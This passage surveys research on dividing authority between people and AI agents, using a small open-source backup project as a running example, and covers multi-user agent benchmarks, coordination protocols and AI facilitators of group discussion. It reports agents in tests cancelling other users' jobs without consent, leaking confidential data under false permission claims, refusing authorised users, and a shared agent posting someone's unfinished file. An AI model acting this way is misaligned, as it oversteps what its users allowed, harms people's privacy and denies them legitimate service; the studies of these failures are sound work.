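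$$EQ(t) - W(\Delta) - \bigl[W(t-D) - W(\Delta-D)\bigr] - C.$$

The team has already paid for waiting until $\Delta$, and from then on the costs build up as if it were $D$ earlier.

In an example with invented numbers, a patch fixes a real fault and the next release is twelve hours away. A maintainer's decision on the patch is worth 10 points on average. The agent's own decision is worth 2, because the agent sometimes merges something harmful. Missing the release subtracts 9 points, and postponing the release by a day subtracts 1. A maintainer at home has a 60% chance of answering within twelve hours, a 30% chance of answering during the following day and a 10% chance of answering later. For a travelling maintainer, the chances are 10%, 10% and 80%.

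With only three possible periods, the integral becomes a sum. If the maintainer is at home, the strategy of asking, waiting twelve hours and then letting the agent decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If the agent postpones the release before it takes over, the strategy is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) + 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 8.8. In the last column of the table, the maintainer is at home but the patch changes the deletion code. The agent's decision is then worth −20 because a mistake can destroy people's backups.

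| Strategy | Maintainer at home | Maintainer travelling | Deletion code, maintainer at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent decides at once | 2.0 | 2.0 | −20.0 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 6.4 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Ask, wait 12 hours, agent decides | 6.8 | **2.8** | −2.0 |
| Ask, wait 12 hours, postpone, wait a day, agent decides | **8.8** | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Ask, wait 12 hours, postpone, keep waiting | 8.7 | 1.9 | **8.7** |

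Postponing the release is worth it if the maintainer is at home, but not if they are travelling and will probably miss the new deadline too. For the deletion code, the project's actual rule (the third row) is worse than waiting indefinitely, and under the best strategy the agent never decides.

Scerri and colleagues showed that no strategy is best in every situation. An agent that has handed a decision to a person should take it back only when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the advantage of the person's judgement. In their estimates for a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking first but eventually acting scored 41.9. For a large meeting in which the user was away from the department and had no active role, asking first scored no higher than acting alone.

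The second version of Friday used a Markov decision process, a model of states, actions, probabilities and rewards from which a program can compute the best action in each state. Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. They never repeated the four failures, and their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. These results were reported by the group that built the system, and there was no comparison group. Users also felt they had less privacy, and some came to meetings early in case their agent decided they were late.

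Two of the project's lessons need no mathematics. The first is that users wanted firm limits, so the researchers let them forbid certain actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime or acting without asking in a given situation. The planning program applied these limits before it maximised anything. The second came from the auctions in which the agents chose who would present at research meetings. Conditions there hardly varied, and the researchers found that three lines of code (ask, wait, then decide) could replace the whole model with nearly the same results. A small software project could probably manage with a few written sequences like this one and a ban on merging changes to the deletion code without approval.

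The formula assumes that the team has a single scale of value. In Electric Elves the developers chose the weights, but in the backup project Joel might rate the harm of missing a release at 9 and Wen at 2. The formula would then give them different "best" strategies from the same facts. The model also treats each decision separately. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that the more questions an agent sends to one person, the less likely that person is to answer any of them promptly.

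### Assistant, arbiter, manager

The level of automation also doesn't specify who has to justify the result. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed sixteen people who regularly used AI systems at work: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work involved automated management decisions such as scheduling or hiring. They found AI in three roles.

For the doctors, AI was an assistant that flagged anomalies or suggested diagnoses. They made the final decision and were accountable for it. They wanted to know which alternatives the AI had considered and when its output might be unreliable, for example because a scan differed from its training data. Experts wanted brief signals that they could check quickly, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from.

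In the banks, an AI arbiter approved or refused loans, and employees had to explain its decisions to customers. One employee described having no explanation to offer when two very similar applicants got different answers. Employees needed reasons they could pass on, advice on what a customer could change, and a way to add context, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster.

In the third group, AI was a manager in the sense that people were expected to follow its output and had to justify departing from it. A recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Workers wanted to see the criteria and to challenge patterns over time, such as the same colleague always getting the same station. They also wanted to keep having the conversations with managers and colleagues that the system had displaced.

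Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the problem of people remaining accountable for outcomes that an AI system partly or fully decided. The bank employees in their study are the clearest case. Each role came from a single sector, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the role from that of the workplace. Many of the systems also recommended or decided things without carrying them out. Still, the findings show why an autonomy level is not enough to determine what help people need. Two "approvers" can need quite different help if only one of them has to face the customer.

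The reviewing agent can hold all three roles in one week. It is an assistant when Wen uses its notes to study a high-risk patch. It is an arbiter when it sends back a contributor's patch and Ruta has to explain why. It is close to a manager when it rates a patch low-risk, because merging becomes the default and anyone who objects delays it. The maintainers have a right to block, but they may hesitate to use it if they have to defend every objection.

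### Patterns for dividing the work

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and agents can share a task. It sets out the situation, who does what, when control passes between parties, and what tends to go wrong. Yurrita and colleagues credit van Zoelen and colleagues with a method for developing solutions for particular human-AI teams and then drawing general patterns from those solutions.

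The backup project already uses two patterns, though nobody has written them down. High-risk patches follow an approval pattern, which is slow, and the approver may get careless. Low-risk patches follow a veto pattern, which is fast but fails when nobody is looking. The maintainers could add an escalation pattern, in which the agent handles routine cases and passes on unusual ones with a note explaining why. This depends on the agent recognising unusual cases, and the reviewing agent failed to do so on the Friday of the bad patch. A fixed list of sensitive files would be cruder but more dependable.

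Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, derives ten patterns from case studies of predictive maintenance, in which companies use data to forecast when a machine will need repair. He presents the patterns as possible variations rather than best practice, and discusses how much organisational effort they take. He warns against leaving people only marginal tasks. If agents handled everything except emergencies, maintainers would have little practice when they faced the hardest problems.

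For agents built on language models, Yurrita and colleagues offer 24 guidelines, which are less specific than patterns. To develop them, they held a workshop with fifteen experts, reviewed 93 empirical papers and tested a draft on ten more experts. Each guideline addresses one or more of four parties: the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer and the surrounding organisation. For example, the agent should keep its messages short and focused on action, the designer should make agents modular, and the organisation should audit the team periodically. The experts thought the guidelines could help prevent problems, but the study didn't measure whether teams that follow them do better.

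In a group of three, one person may be several of these parties at once. Joel, for example, is the designer, a user and one of the three members of the organisation. The others can at least make sure that someone else also checks Joel's settings.

The table below shows one way to divide authority over patches. Most low-risk patches still merge automatically, because three volunteers can't read everything, but merging is somewhat slower where a mistake would be permanent. Neither agent assigns work to the maintainers or has a vote.

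| Power | Who holds it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose | Anyone, including outside contributors and the reviewing agent | A proposal changes nothing until someone merges it. |
| Approve | One named maintainer who didn't write the patch, for every high-risk patch, every patch by the reviewing agent, and any change to code that deletes or restores backups. Other low-risk patches need no approval. | Users can't get lost backups back, and a named person can't assume that someone else will look. The reviewing agent shouldn't clear its own work. |
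| Block | Any one maintainer, with no reason needed at first. The reviewing agent can send a patch back, but the contributor can appeal to a maintainer. | Delaying a good patch costs a few days, while merging a bad one can cost users their data. People object more readily if they don't have to defend it. Contributors need someone who can answer for a refusal. |
| Execute | The merging agent, and only when the conditions for that kind of patch are met | This is routine work that needs no judgement, and a single route into the shared code leaves a single record. |
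| Audit | Ruta and Wen in turn, each reading a sample of the automatic merges once a month | Joel would be checking Joel's own settings. The agents can collect the records, but a fault in the reviewing agent could also affect its account of what it did. |
| Switch off | Any one maintainer, at any time. Restarting takes two. | Stopping the agents costs little and may be urgent, while restarting them can wait for a second opinion. |

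## One agent for everyone or one agent each

This division of powers assumes that Ruta, Joel and Wen share the reviewing agent and the merging agent. Each maintainer could instead have a personal agent that reads patches, looks after that maintainer's priorities and deals with the other two maintainers' agents. A shared agent has to reconcile what all three maintainers want. A personal agent avoids this because it serves only one person, but it has to coordinate with the other agents, and such agents have coordinated badly in tests.

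### A formula for several principals

The weighted sum that Yang and colleagues use for a shared agent with $N$ users can be written like this:

$$\text{maximise}\quad w_1U_1(a) + w_2U_2(a) + \dots + w_NU_N(a) \quad \text{over all permitted actions } a$$

$U_i(a)$ measures how good action $a$ is for user $i$, given their private information and level of authority. The nonnegative weight $w_i$ sets how much that benefit counts. A policy determines which actions the agent may take.

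The policy can contain precedence rules, which stop the agent from satisfying one user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. It can also contain access rules, which stop the agent from revealing private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorise. Both kinds of rule are absolute, like the bans that users of Electric Elves could set, while the benefits in the sum can be traded against each other.

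Suppose the maintainers disagree about when the merging agent should apply a low-risk patch, and each rates three options from 0 to 10. The last three columns give the weighted sums, with the winner in bold.

| Option | Ruta | Joel | Wen | Equal weights | Joel counts double | Wen counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 12 hours | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 | **25** | 16 |
| After 48 hours | 7 | 6 | 5 | **18** | 24 | 23 |
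| Only with approval | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 17 | **25** |

Each option wins in one column even though nobody's preferences change, so whoever sets the weights can decide the result. Equal weights are the obvious choice for three volunteers, though they assume that a point from Joel means the same as a point from Wen. If the scale had no upper limit, Joel could win by rating the twelve-hour wait at 14.

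The maintainers have never set any weights, but the agents' instructions, which Joel writes, have much the same effect. Leaving the weights out wouldn't make an agent neutral. Yang and colleagues warn that a model with no rule for conflicts may favour the most assertive wording or the role that comes up most often. The reviewing agent had no such rule when Ruta told it to be stricter and Joel told it to raise fewer minor points. In interviews by Qadri and colleagues, a member of one team compared the team's shared agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing."

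Yang and colleagues used a fixed hierarchy in some of their tests, with chief executives at the top and interns at the bottom. They call it "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on factors such as ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. Ranking people by seniority alone could entrench existing imbalances of power.

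They also tested whether models would follow an order in which the most junior job title had the most authority. The instructions explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of four models did about as well as before, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 6.7 percentage points. That could matter in a volunteer project, where the newest member may know a piece of code best.

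### How well models serve several users

Muses-Bench, the set of tests that Yang and colleagues built, measures how well a model follows such rules once somebody has fixed them. It doesn't test whether a model can find fair weights. They ran 26 models through three scenarios:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Users of different rank send requests at the same time. The agent has to choose which to follow and then carry them out.
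- **Access control.** The agent guards confidential information, such as salaries. It has to answer the people entitled to see it and refuse the rest, some of whom falsely claim to have permission.
- **Meetings.** The agent finds out when people are free and picks a time that suits everyone who has to attend.

Nearly every model was less accurate when instructions conflicted than when they were compatible. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. Stronger models lost less. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and that of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

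Telling the models more about the rules didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues gave four models a register that listed each person and their authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. One model improved by 7.3 points, another got worse by 5.8, and the changes in the other two could have been chance. A written policy can settle which maintainer takes precedence, but putting it in an agent's instructions doesn't ensure that the agent will apply it.

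In the access tests, a model could score well on secrecy by refusing almost everyone, so Yang and colleagues also scored how well it served people who were entitled to an answer.

| Model | Kept information from unauthorised users | Served authorised users | Scheduled a valid meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
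| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but often failed to give information to people who had a right to it. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so the trade-off may reflect weaknesses in particular models more than a general limit.

Models also tended to keep secrets less reliably as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's secrecy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A group that tests an agent with one or two trick questions could easily miss this decline. Yang and colleagues conclude that software outside the model should check who may see what.

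The evidence is mixed on whether having several users present causes the leaks. When Yang and colleagues reran the access tests with one user at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's secrecy fell by 6.6 points over the conversation, compared with 20.2 in the group. The three other models leaked more when alone with an attacker, perhaps because legitimate users in the group had helped keep the models focused on the policy. All four models served authorised users better one at a time.

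The meeting test is the closest of the three to the backup project, because everyone's benefit has equal weight. It was also the hardest, and even GLM-5.3, which did best, failed in about a fifth of cases. An agent failed if it reached no agreement, chose a time that somebody had ruled out, or assumed that somebody was free without asking.

In one variation, a single organiser spoke for everyone, with the calendars unchanged. This raised success by 15 to 32 points in the four models tested. The agent still had to solve the same scheduling problem but no longer had to keep track of who had said what. For three maintainers, the easiest improvement may be to settle a disagreement among themselves and have one person tell the agent the result.

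### Teams of personal agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared three ways for AI agents to serve a group. In the first, a single agent, called a coordinator, served every user. In the second, each user had a personal agent, and the agents couldn't message each other. In the third, they could. The researchers tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, 74 of which make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

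The scenarios came from four environments in which users want different things from one limited resource. Researchers share an overnight computing budget, developers share the machines that test patches before a release, patients share a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or colleagues share a food order or a booking. Each task was simple enough for a current model to do alone, so that failures would come mainly from poor coordination.

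Teams did worse than the coordinator in every environment. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

| Environment | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team that can talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of merged patches, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
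| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth environment, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs that would use 288 million tokens (the small units of text that a model produces), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs supply evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Rosa's could wait until Friday, and she tells her agent so. The coordinator reads all four requests together and can see which jobs to drop. In a team, each agent starts with only one researcher's request, and none is responsible for the whole budget.

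As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Larger teams also scored lower, partly because they spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. Similarly, on the Friday of the bad merge, three people received a notice and none of them acted.

The environment let any agent cancel or shrink any job, and some agents did this to other users' jobs without consent. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models did so roughly four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. A separate model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's.

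Runs with this kind of interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that cancels a low-value job frees up budget for a more valuable one, which raises the total even if the job's owner has good reason to be angry. This comparison has the same problem as the formula, because the scores depend on values that the researchers, not the group, assigned to each person's work.

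### When talking didn't help

Being able to talk made a large difference in the budget scenarios, where silent teams of Opus 5 agents reached only 7% of the best possible value. In the clinic, silent teams did at least as well as talking ones with every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. For Opus 5, the silent team succeeded in 81% of cases and the talking team in about 70%.

This is probably because the clinic's agents already shared a calendar and patient notes. If one agent wrote down that a patient was taking a new medicine, the next agent to open the record would see it. Paliskara and colleagues describe this as implicit communication. A software project has similar records in its patches, comments and test results, so its agents may need good notes more than a chat channel.

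Agents often had information they didn't use. In some clinic scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients in those scenarios whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Many of these patients got an appointment on a later day because the agents were reluctant to move a routine booking. The agents needed a clearer instruction on how to act on what they knew.

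In the shared orders and bookings, messages often arrived too late to matter. In at least 94% of completed runs, other agents sent the user's request to the agent completing the order, but in only 47% to 67% did that agent have the message when it acted. Most teams also made at least one edit that went against the request.

### What closed the gap

The remedies differed by environment. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead beat leaderless teams at every size, even when the lead could only advise. When the lead also had to rank jobs strictly by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator. This comparison slightly favours the lead, because it was told to spend the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

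The software release shows that a lead without a clear basis for deciding can make things worse. Four developers each wanted a patch merged before a deadline, and in the hardest scenario there was only one machine to run the tests. The figures are percentages of the best possible result:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team without a lead | 65 | 55 |
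| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team with a charter to agree on an order by value | 81 | 58 |
| Team that knows the release manager's order of priority | 97 | 67 |
| Team with a lead, that order, and an instruction to drop the last patch at once | 95 | 96 |

Some of these figures come from only five runs, and the coordinator didn't know the release manager's order, but the differences are large. Once somebody had decided which patch mattered most, the Opus 5 agents didn't need a lead. Sonnet 5 agents also needed to know that the last patch was out, so that its owner would stop using the test machine.

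In the clinic, better instructions were enough to raise success rates. The most effective set told agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit instead of an alternative, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both improved rates are above the coordinators' scores, though the coordinators worked without these instructions.

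For shared orders, putting a lead in charge of checkout did no better than rerunning the failed cases. When the software instead blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of previously failed runs, compared with about 46% on a plain rerun.

Most of these remedies gave the agents a decision that a group of people could have made in advance, such as which work comes first or when an urgent case may displace a routine one. The block on unread messages instead forces a step that agents tend to skip. The backup project's maintainers could use both kinds of remedy. They could rank the types of patch that matter most before a release and have the merging agent refuse to apply any patch with an unanswered comment from a maintainer.

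### Disagreement among equals

A release manager can set an order of priority because the developers accept that the release manager decides. Ruta, Joel and Wen have nobody with that authority. In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) designed a protocol (a fixed set of messages and rules for exchanging them) for agents whose principals have no authority over each other's agents. They point out that nobody in that situation can impose an end to a dispute. The principals have to agree, follow a rule they accepted earlier, or go to an arbiter they have agreed on.

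The protocol runs through a program called a session coordinator. Unlike the coordinator in *Worse Together*, it doesn't do the users' work. It keeps the order of events and enforces the rules:

1. An agent announces what it intends to do and which files or other resources it will touch.
2. The session coordinator compares this with the other agents' announcements. If two overlap, it sends a conflict report to the agents involved.
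3. Each agent replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it.
4. If the dispute continues, a participant can escalate it to the arbiter, whose decision is binding.
5. If nobody resolves it before a deadline, the session coordinator freezes the contested resources, and no agent can make new changes to them.

Qian and colleagues tried this with two agents working on the same web application. Alice's agent set out to fix a security fault in two files, and Bob's set out to remove duplicated code from those files and a third. After the conflict report, both agents independently concluded that the security fix should go first. Bob's agent then tried to submit work based on the old files, and the session coordinator rejected the submission until the agent had redone the work on top of Alice's fix.

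Agreement came easily there because one task was clearly more urgent. In a second trial, agents for a father, a mother and a child planned a five-day trip. The father's agent proposed camping on the second and third days, while the mother's proposed a small hotel on the second. The agents settled on one night of each.

The backup project lets a low-risk patch through if nobody responds within twelve hours, whereas MPAC's freeze keeps contested files as they are if nobody responds after a dispute. The freeze is the safer default for code that deletes backups, but it favors members who prefer the current version. They can keep it by disputing every change and never settling, unless the group has an arbiter who will decide. With three maintainers, the third could arbitrate between the other two if they have no stake in the matter themselves.

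MPAC would probably not have prevented the bad merge. The session coordinator checks for overlaps between announced plans, and on that Friday nobody else had announced a plan to touch the deletion code. The coordinator compares lists of resources, so it could also miss two changes in different files that break each other.

The evidence for the protocol is thin because it comes from a single comparison. Three agents reviewing the same patch lost 3 seconds to waiting and rework with the protocol and 69 seconds without it. The agents without the protocol had to take turns, so part of the saving came from working in parallel. Qian and colleagues describe the protocol as a draft. It assumes that the program coordinating the session is honest, and if that program fails, every agent has to stop making changes.

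### Evidence from real people

Both benchmarks use simulated users. *Worse Together* scripts them, while Muses-Bench has a language model, DeepSeek-V3, play them in its access and meeting tests. When Yang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with a weaker model, success at scheduling meetings fell by 3 to 28 points, so the scores partly depend on how well the simulated users behave. Paid raters found most of the sampled scenarios plausible, but that doesn't show that real people would respond as the simulated users did. Real researchers who share a budget could also phone each other, agree on an order and tell their agents.

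*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with only twenty students, in ten pairs, who worked remotely on programming problems for seventeen minutes at a time. In one condition, each pair shared an AI assistant that both students could see. In another, each student in the pair had a personal assistant, and in a third, students worked alone with an assistant. The assistant mostly offered hints according to preset rules, so it wasn't an agent in the sense used here.

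| Result | Shared assistant | Personal assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How disruptive the assistant felt (1 to 7) | 2.71 | 6.18 |
| Felt responsibility to understand suggestions before using them (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 2.60 |
| Suggestions that students used or discussed | 67% | 45% |
| Subtasks finished, out of three | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In a study by Daryanto and colleagues, students preferred the shared assistant by a wide margin, but it didn't make them measurably more productive. Several said they took more care because their partner could see what they asked. One said that with personal assistants, the partners had different information and drifted apart. These students had a common task and nothing to hide from each other, so the results might be different for people who disagree about the goal.

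### Loyalty, privacy and control

The main argument for personal agents is that people sometimes disagree about the goal. Suppose Joel and Wen each want help writing to the housing co-op about the bad merge, and each thinks the other is more to blame. A shared agent can't argue Joel's case without working against Wen. *Worse Together* doesn't measure this, because it scores the outcome for the group.

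An agent that talks to other people on its principal's behalf has to balance loyalty to the principal against helpfulness to the person it is talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) calls this the multi-party loyalty problem. It doesn't arise in the single-user setting that most agents are designed for. *Loyal Agents* (2026) connects the problem to principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party acts for another and the two have different interests and information.

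However, a personal agent doesn't always protect its user's interests. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but came to involve other people. In some of these studies, pressure from the other side led an agent to reveal its user's negotiating limits or make concessions. Firmer instructions to protect the user helped, but they could also make agents refuse legitimate requests.

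Privacy also favours personal agents, up to a point. The shared agent that Qadri and colleagues studied once posted a link to someone's unfinished poster from the team's folder. It had permission to open the file, but the person making the poster hadn't wanted anyone to see it yet. Some teams moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places the agent couldn't read. The developers had already kept private chats with the agent out of its group conversations. That protected people but made the agent less useful, because it couldn't act on what they had told it in confidence. A good project manager routinely uses private information without repeating it.

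A personal agent avoids some of these problems because its principal decides what it can read. It can still expose information about people who never agreed to use it. A personal agent with access to Wen's email might have connected the patch with the user whose machine sat idle for weeks, and warned Wen in time. But that user had written only to Wen, and the message might have contained details the user wouldn't want an agent to store or pass on.

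The third argument concerns control. Anyone who can change a shared agent's instructions, whether a well-meaning maintainer like Joel or an intruder, can influence every decision it makes. With three personal agents, nobody can redirect all of them at once. But if each one can merge patches, an intruder has three ways into the project instead of one. Separate agents also tend to need a shared component, such as MPAC's session coordinator, which becomes a new point of control.

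Chen and colleagues counted 118 examples of risk in the studies they reviewed. Shared assistants were the main source of poor coordination and of confusion about who had said what. Trouble over authority came mostly from assistants that dealt with other people on one user's behalf. Information leaked under both arrangements. Researchers had built or tested a response in only 27% of the examples, and Chen and colleagues found no demonstrated method for turning several people's preferences into a plan that is both workable and fair. Their counts don't show how common each problem is in practice, and the review can't show which arrangement is better overall because they didn't collect benefits systematically.

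The evidence favours letting only one agent change a resource that a small group shares. The simulated teams did worst when several agents could each act on the same budget or booking and none was responsible for the whole. The case for personal agents is strongest when they give advice, because loyalty and privacy matter there and a mistake changes nothing by itself. In the backup project, the three maintainers could keep one merging agent, require two people to approve changes to its settings, and let anyone who wants a personal agent use it to read patches and raise concerns. Wen's agent could then warn Wen about the deletion code, and Wen could block the patch.

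## What an agent does to a group's discussion

Any one maintainer can block a patch, but all three must decide bigger questions together, such as how the program should delete old backups from now on. An agent can take several roles in that discussion. A facilitator manages the conversation without taking sides, for instance by summarising what people have said or asking a quiet member to speak. An ordinary member contributes its own facts and opinions. A drafter writes compromises for the others to accept or amend, and an appointed devil's advocate argues against whatever the group is about to agree on.

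Most of the systems that researchers have tested in these roles could only send messages, so they are agents in a loose sense. The experiments also measure different things. People may enjoy a discussion more, share more facts or agree more often without making better decisions. For most group decisions, nobody can say afterwards which choice was best, so psychologists often use an exercise with a known right answer.

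### The hidden profile task

In a hidden profile task, members can identify the best option only if they pool facts that each of them holds alone. Suppose the maintainers are deciding whether to repair the deletion code by restoring the old rule, which kept the latest thirty copies, or by having the program move old copies to a holding folder for ninety days before deleting them.

All three maintainers know the old rule's two advantages: it has worked for years, and the manual already describes it. The holding folder has three advantages, but each maintainer knows only one. Wen has read emails from users who want to undo a deletion. Ruta knows that the existing tests could cover the folder. Joel knows of a similar program whose code they could reuse. In this example, every advantage counts equally.

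| | Known advantages of the old rule | Known advantages of the holding folder | Better option on those facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruta | 2 | 1 | Old rule |
| Joel | 2 | 1 | Old rule |
| Wen | 2 | 1 | Old rule |
| All three together | 2 | 3 | Holding folder |

If the three voted immediately, they would all choose the old rule. If only two of them share what they know, the options tie at two advantages each, so all three have to share.

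Discussion tends to bring up facts everyone already knows rather than facts only one person knows, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose each maintainer has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact all three know then comes up with probability $1-(1-0.5)^3$, or 87.5%, because any of them might mention it. A fact only Wen knows comes up half the time, and the chance that all three private facts come up is 12.5%. If a facilitator got everyone to mention 60% of what they know, that chance would still be only about 22%.

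People also tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). In the backup project, Ruta, Joel and Wen each knew a fact that counted against the bad patch, but they never had a discussion where they could share what they knew.

### Facilitators

Alsobay and colleagues gave a hidden profile task to 281 groups of five people. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The full set of thirty facts clearly favoured a city called Eldoron, but each member's own facts favoured another, Myloria. Some groups had no help, and some saw a message at the start encouraging them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, that knew nothing about the cities. In all, 1,475 people took part.

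| Help | Groups | Groups in which everyone added a new fact | Groups that chose the best city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 | 39% | 31% |
| One message | 71 | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 61% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o as a facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, who were other participants and not professionals. Some people found being named useful, while others felt singled out.

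However, the groups didn't choose better. The differences in the last column could be due to chance (p = 0.42), and the experiment was large enough to show that a big improvement is unlikely. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with GPT-4o having any effect from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, compared with no help.

Missing facts were only part of the problem. If the groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 60% of those without help and 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen Eldoron, but only 31% and 23% did. Groups seem to have given more weight to facts about Myloria, which everyone had reason to prefer at the start, and a facilitator that draws out facts doesn't change how people weigh them.

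Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with 138 groups of three, who chose between candidates for a university post. Their facilitator, built on GPT-5, didn't know the candidates' ratings either. Whenever someone wrote a message, the facilitator scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and arguing for an alternative. It wrote to the group only if the best response scored above 70. In a second version, each member had a private facilitator that worked the same way.

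Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the best candidate. With a shared facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the same number did with private facilitators.

Several things could explain why this facilitator helped when GPT-4o hadn't. It used a newer model and challenged early agreement. It also spoke when it judged a message would be useful, whereas GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, averaging 79 words a message. The task was easier in one respect, too, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so members didn't all start out leaning toward the same wrong choice. Neither experiment can separate these explanations.

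The two teams also counted success differently. Alsobay and colleagues required only a majority, while Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct, and paid a bonus, only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from persuading a last holdout. The transcripts offer some support for this. Groups without help revealed an average of 1.7 of their six private facts about the best candidate, and groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9. That difference could be due to chance, yet the groups with private facilitators did far better.

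Persuading a holdout to join the majority helps only when the majority is right. In the backup project, the holdout might be Wen, who has read an email that nobody else has.

Participants in this experiment rated the shared facilitator above the private ones on seven of eight questions, and the students in the study by Daryanto and colleagues also preferred a shared assistant. The participants in this experiment were strangers who met once over text, whereas three maintainers who have worked together for years may already know who tends to stay quiet, and why.

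An AI system can also help before the discussion starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) covers 391 small-group deliberations. Some participants first reflected on their own position with a chatbot that structured their thinking without steering it. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of deliberation quality than those of people who hadn't reflected beforehand, and 0.27 higher than those of people who had reflected unaided. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed. A higher score on this index doesn't necessarily mean the group makes a better decision.

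### Whether a neutral facilitator is neutral

Many group decisions depend on what people value, and pooling information won't settle them. At Google DeepMind, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied one such decision in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They had 879 people, in groups of three, divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members split a budget among three charities on their own, then talked for five minutes, then each made a final split. The more closely a group's members agreed, the more its choices counted toward the donations.

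In the smaller of two studies, 68 groups tried three different models as facilitators. In the larger, each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that stepped in when it found specific problems, such as agreement without reasons.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the median score after discussion was already 100 out of 100. Participants still preferred to have a facilitator and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. But in the transcripts, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, and groups wrote slightly fewer messages of their own, 14 per round instead of 15. A facilitator can widen participation, as GPT-4o did when it brought in quiet members in the experiment with the cities, but people's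 impressions are poor evidence that it has.

The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money among the charities. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summarising one. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. With nine charities and two facilitators, a few differences could appear by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain these two (p < 0.001). A second experiment designed to test for the effect would show whether it is real.

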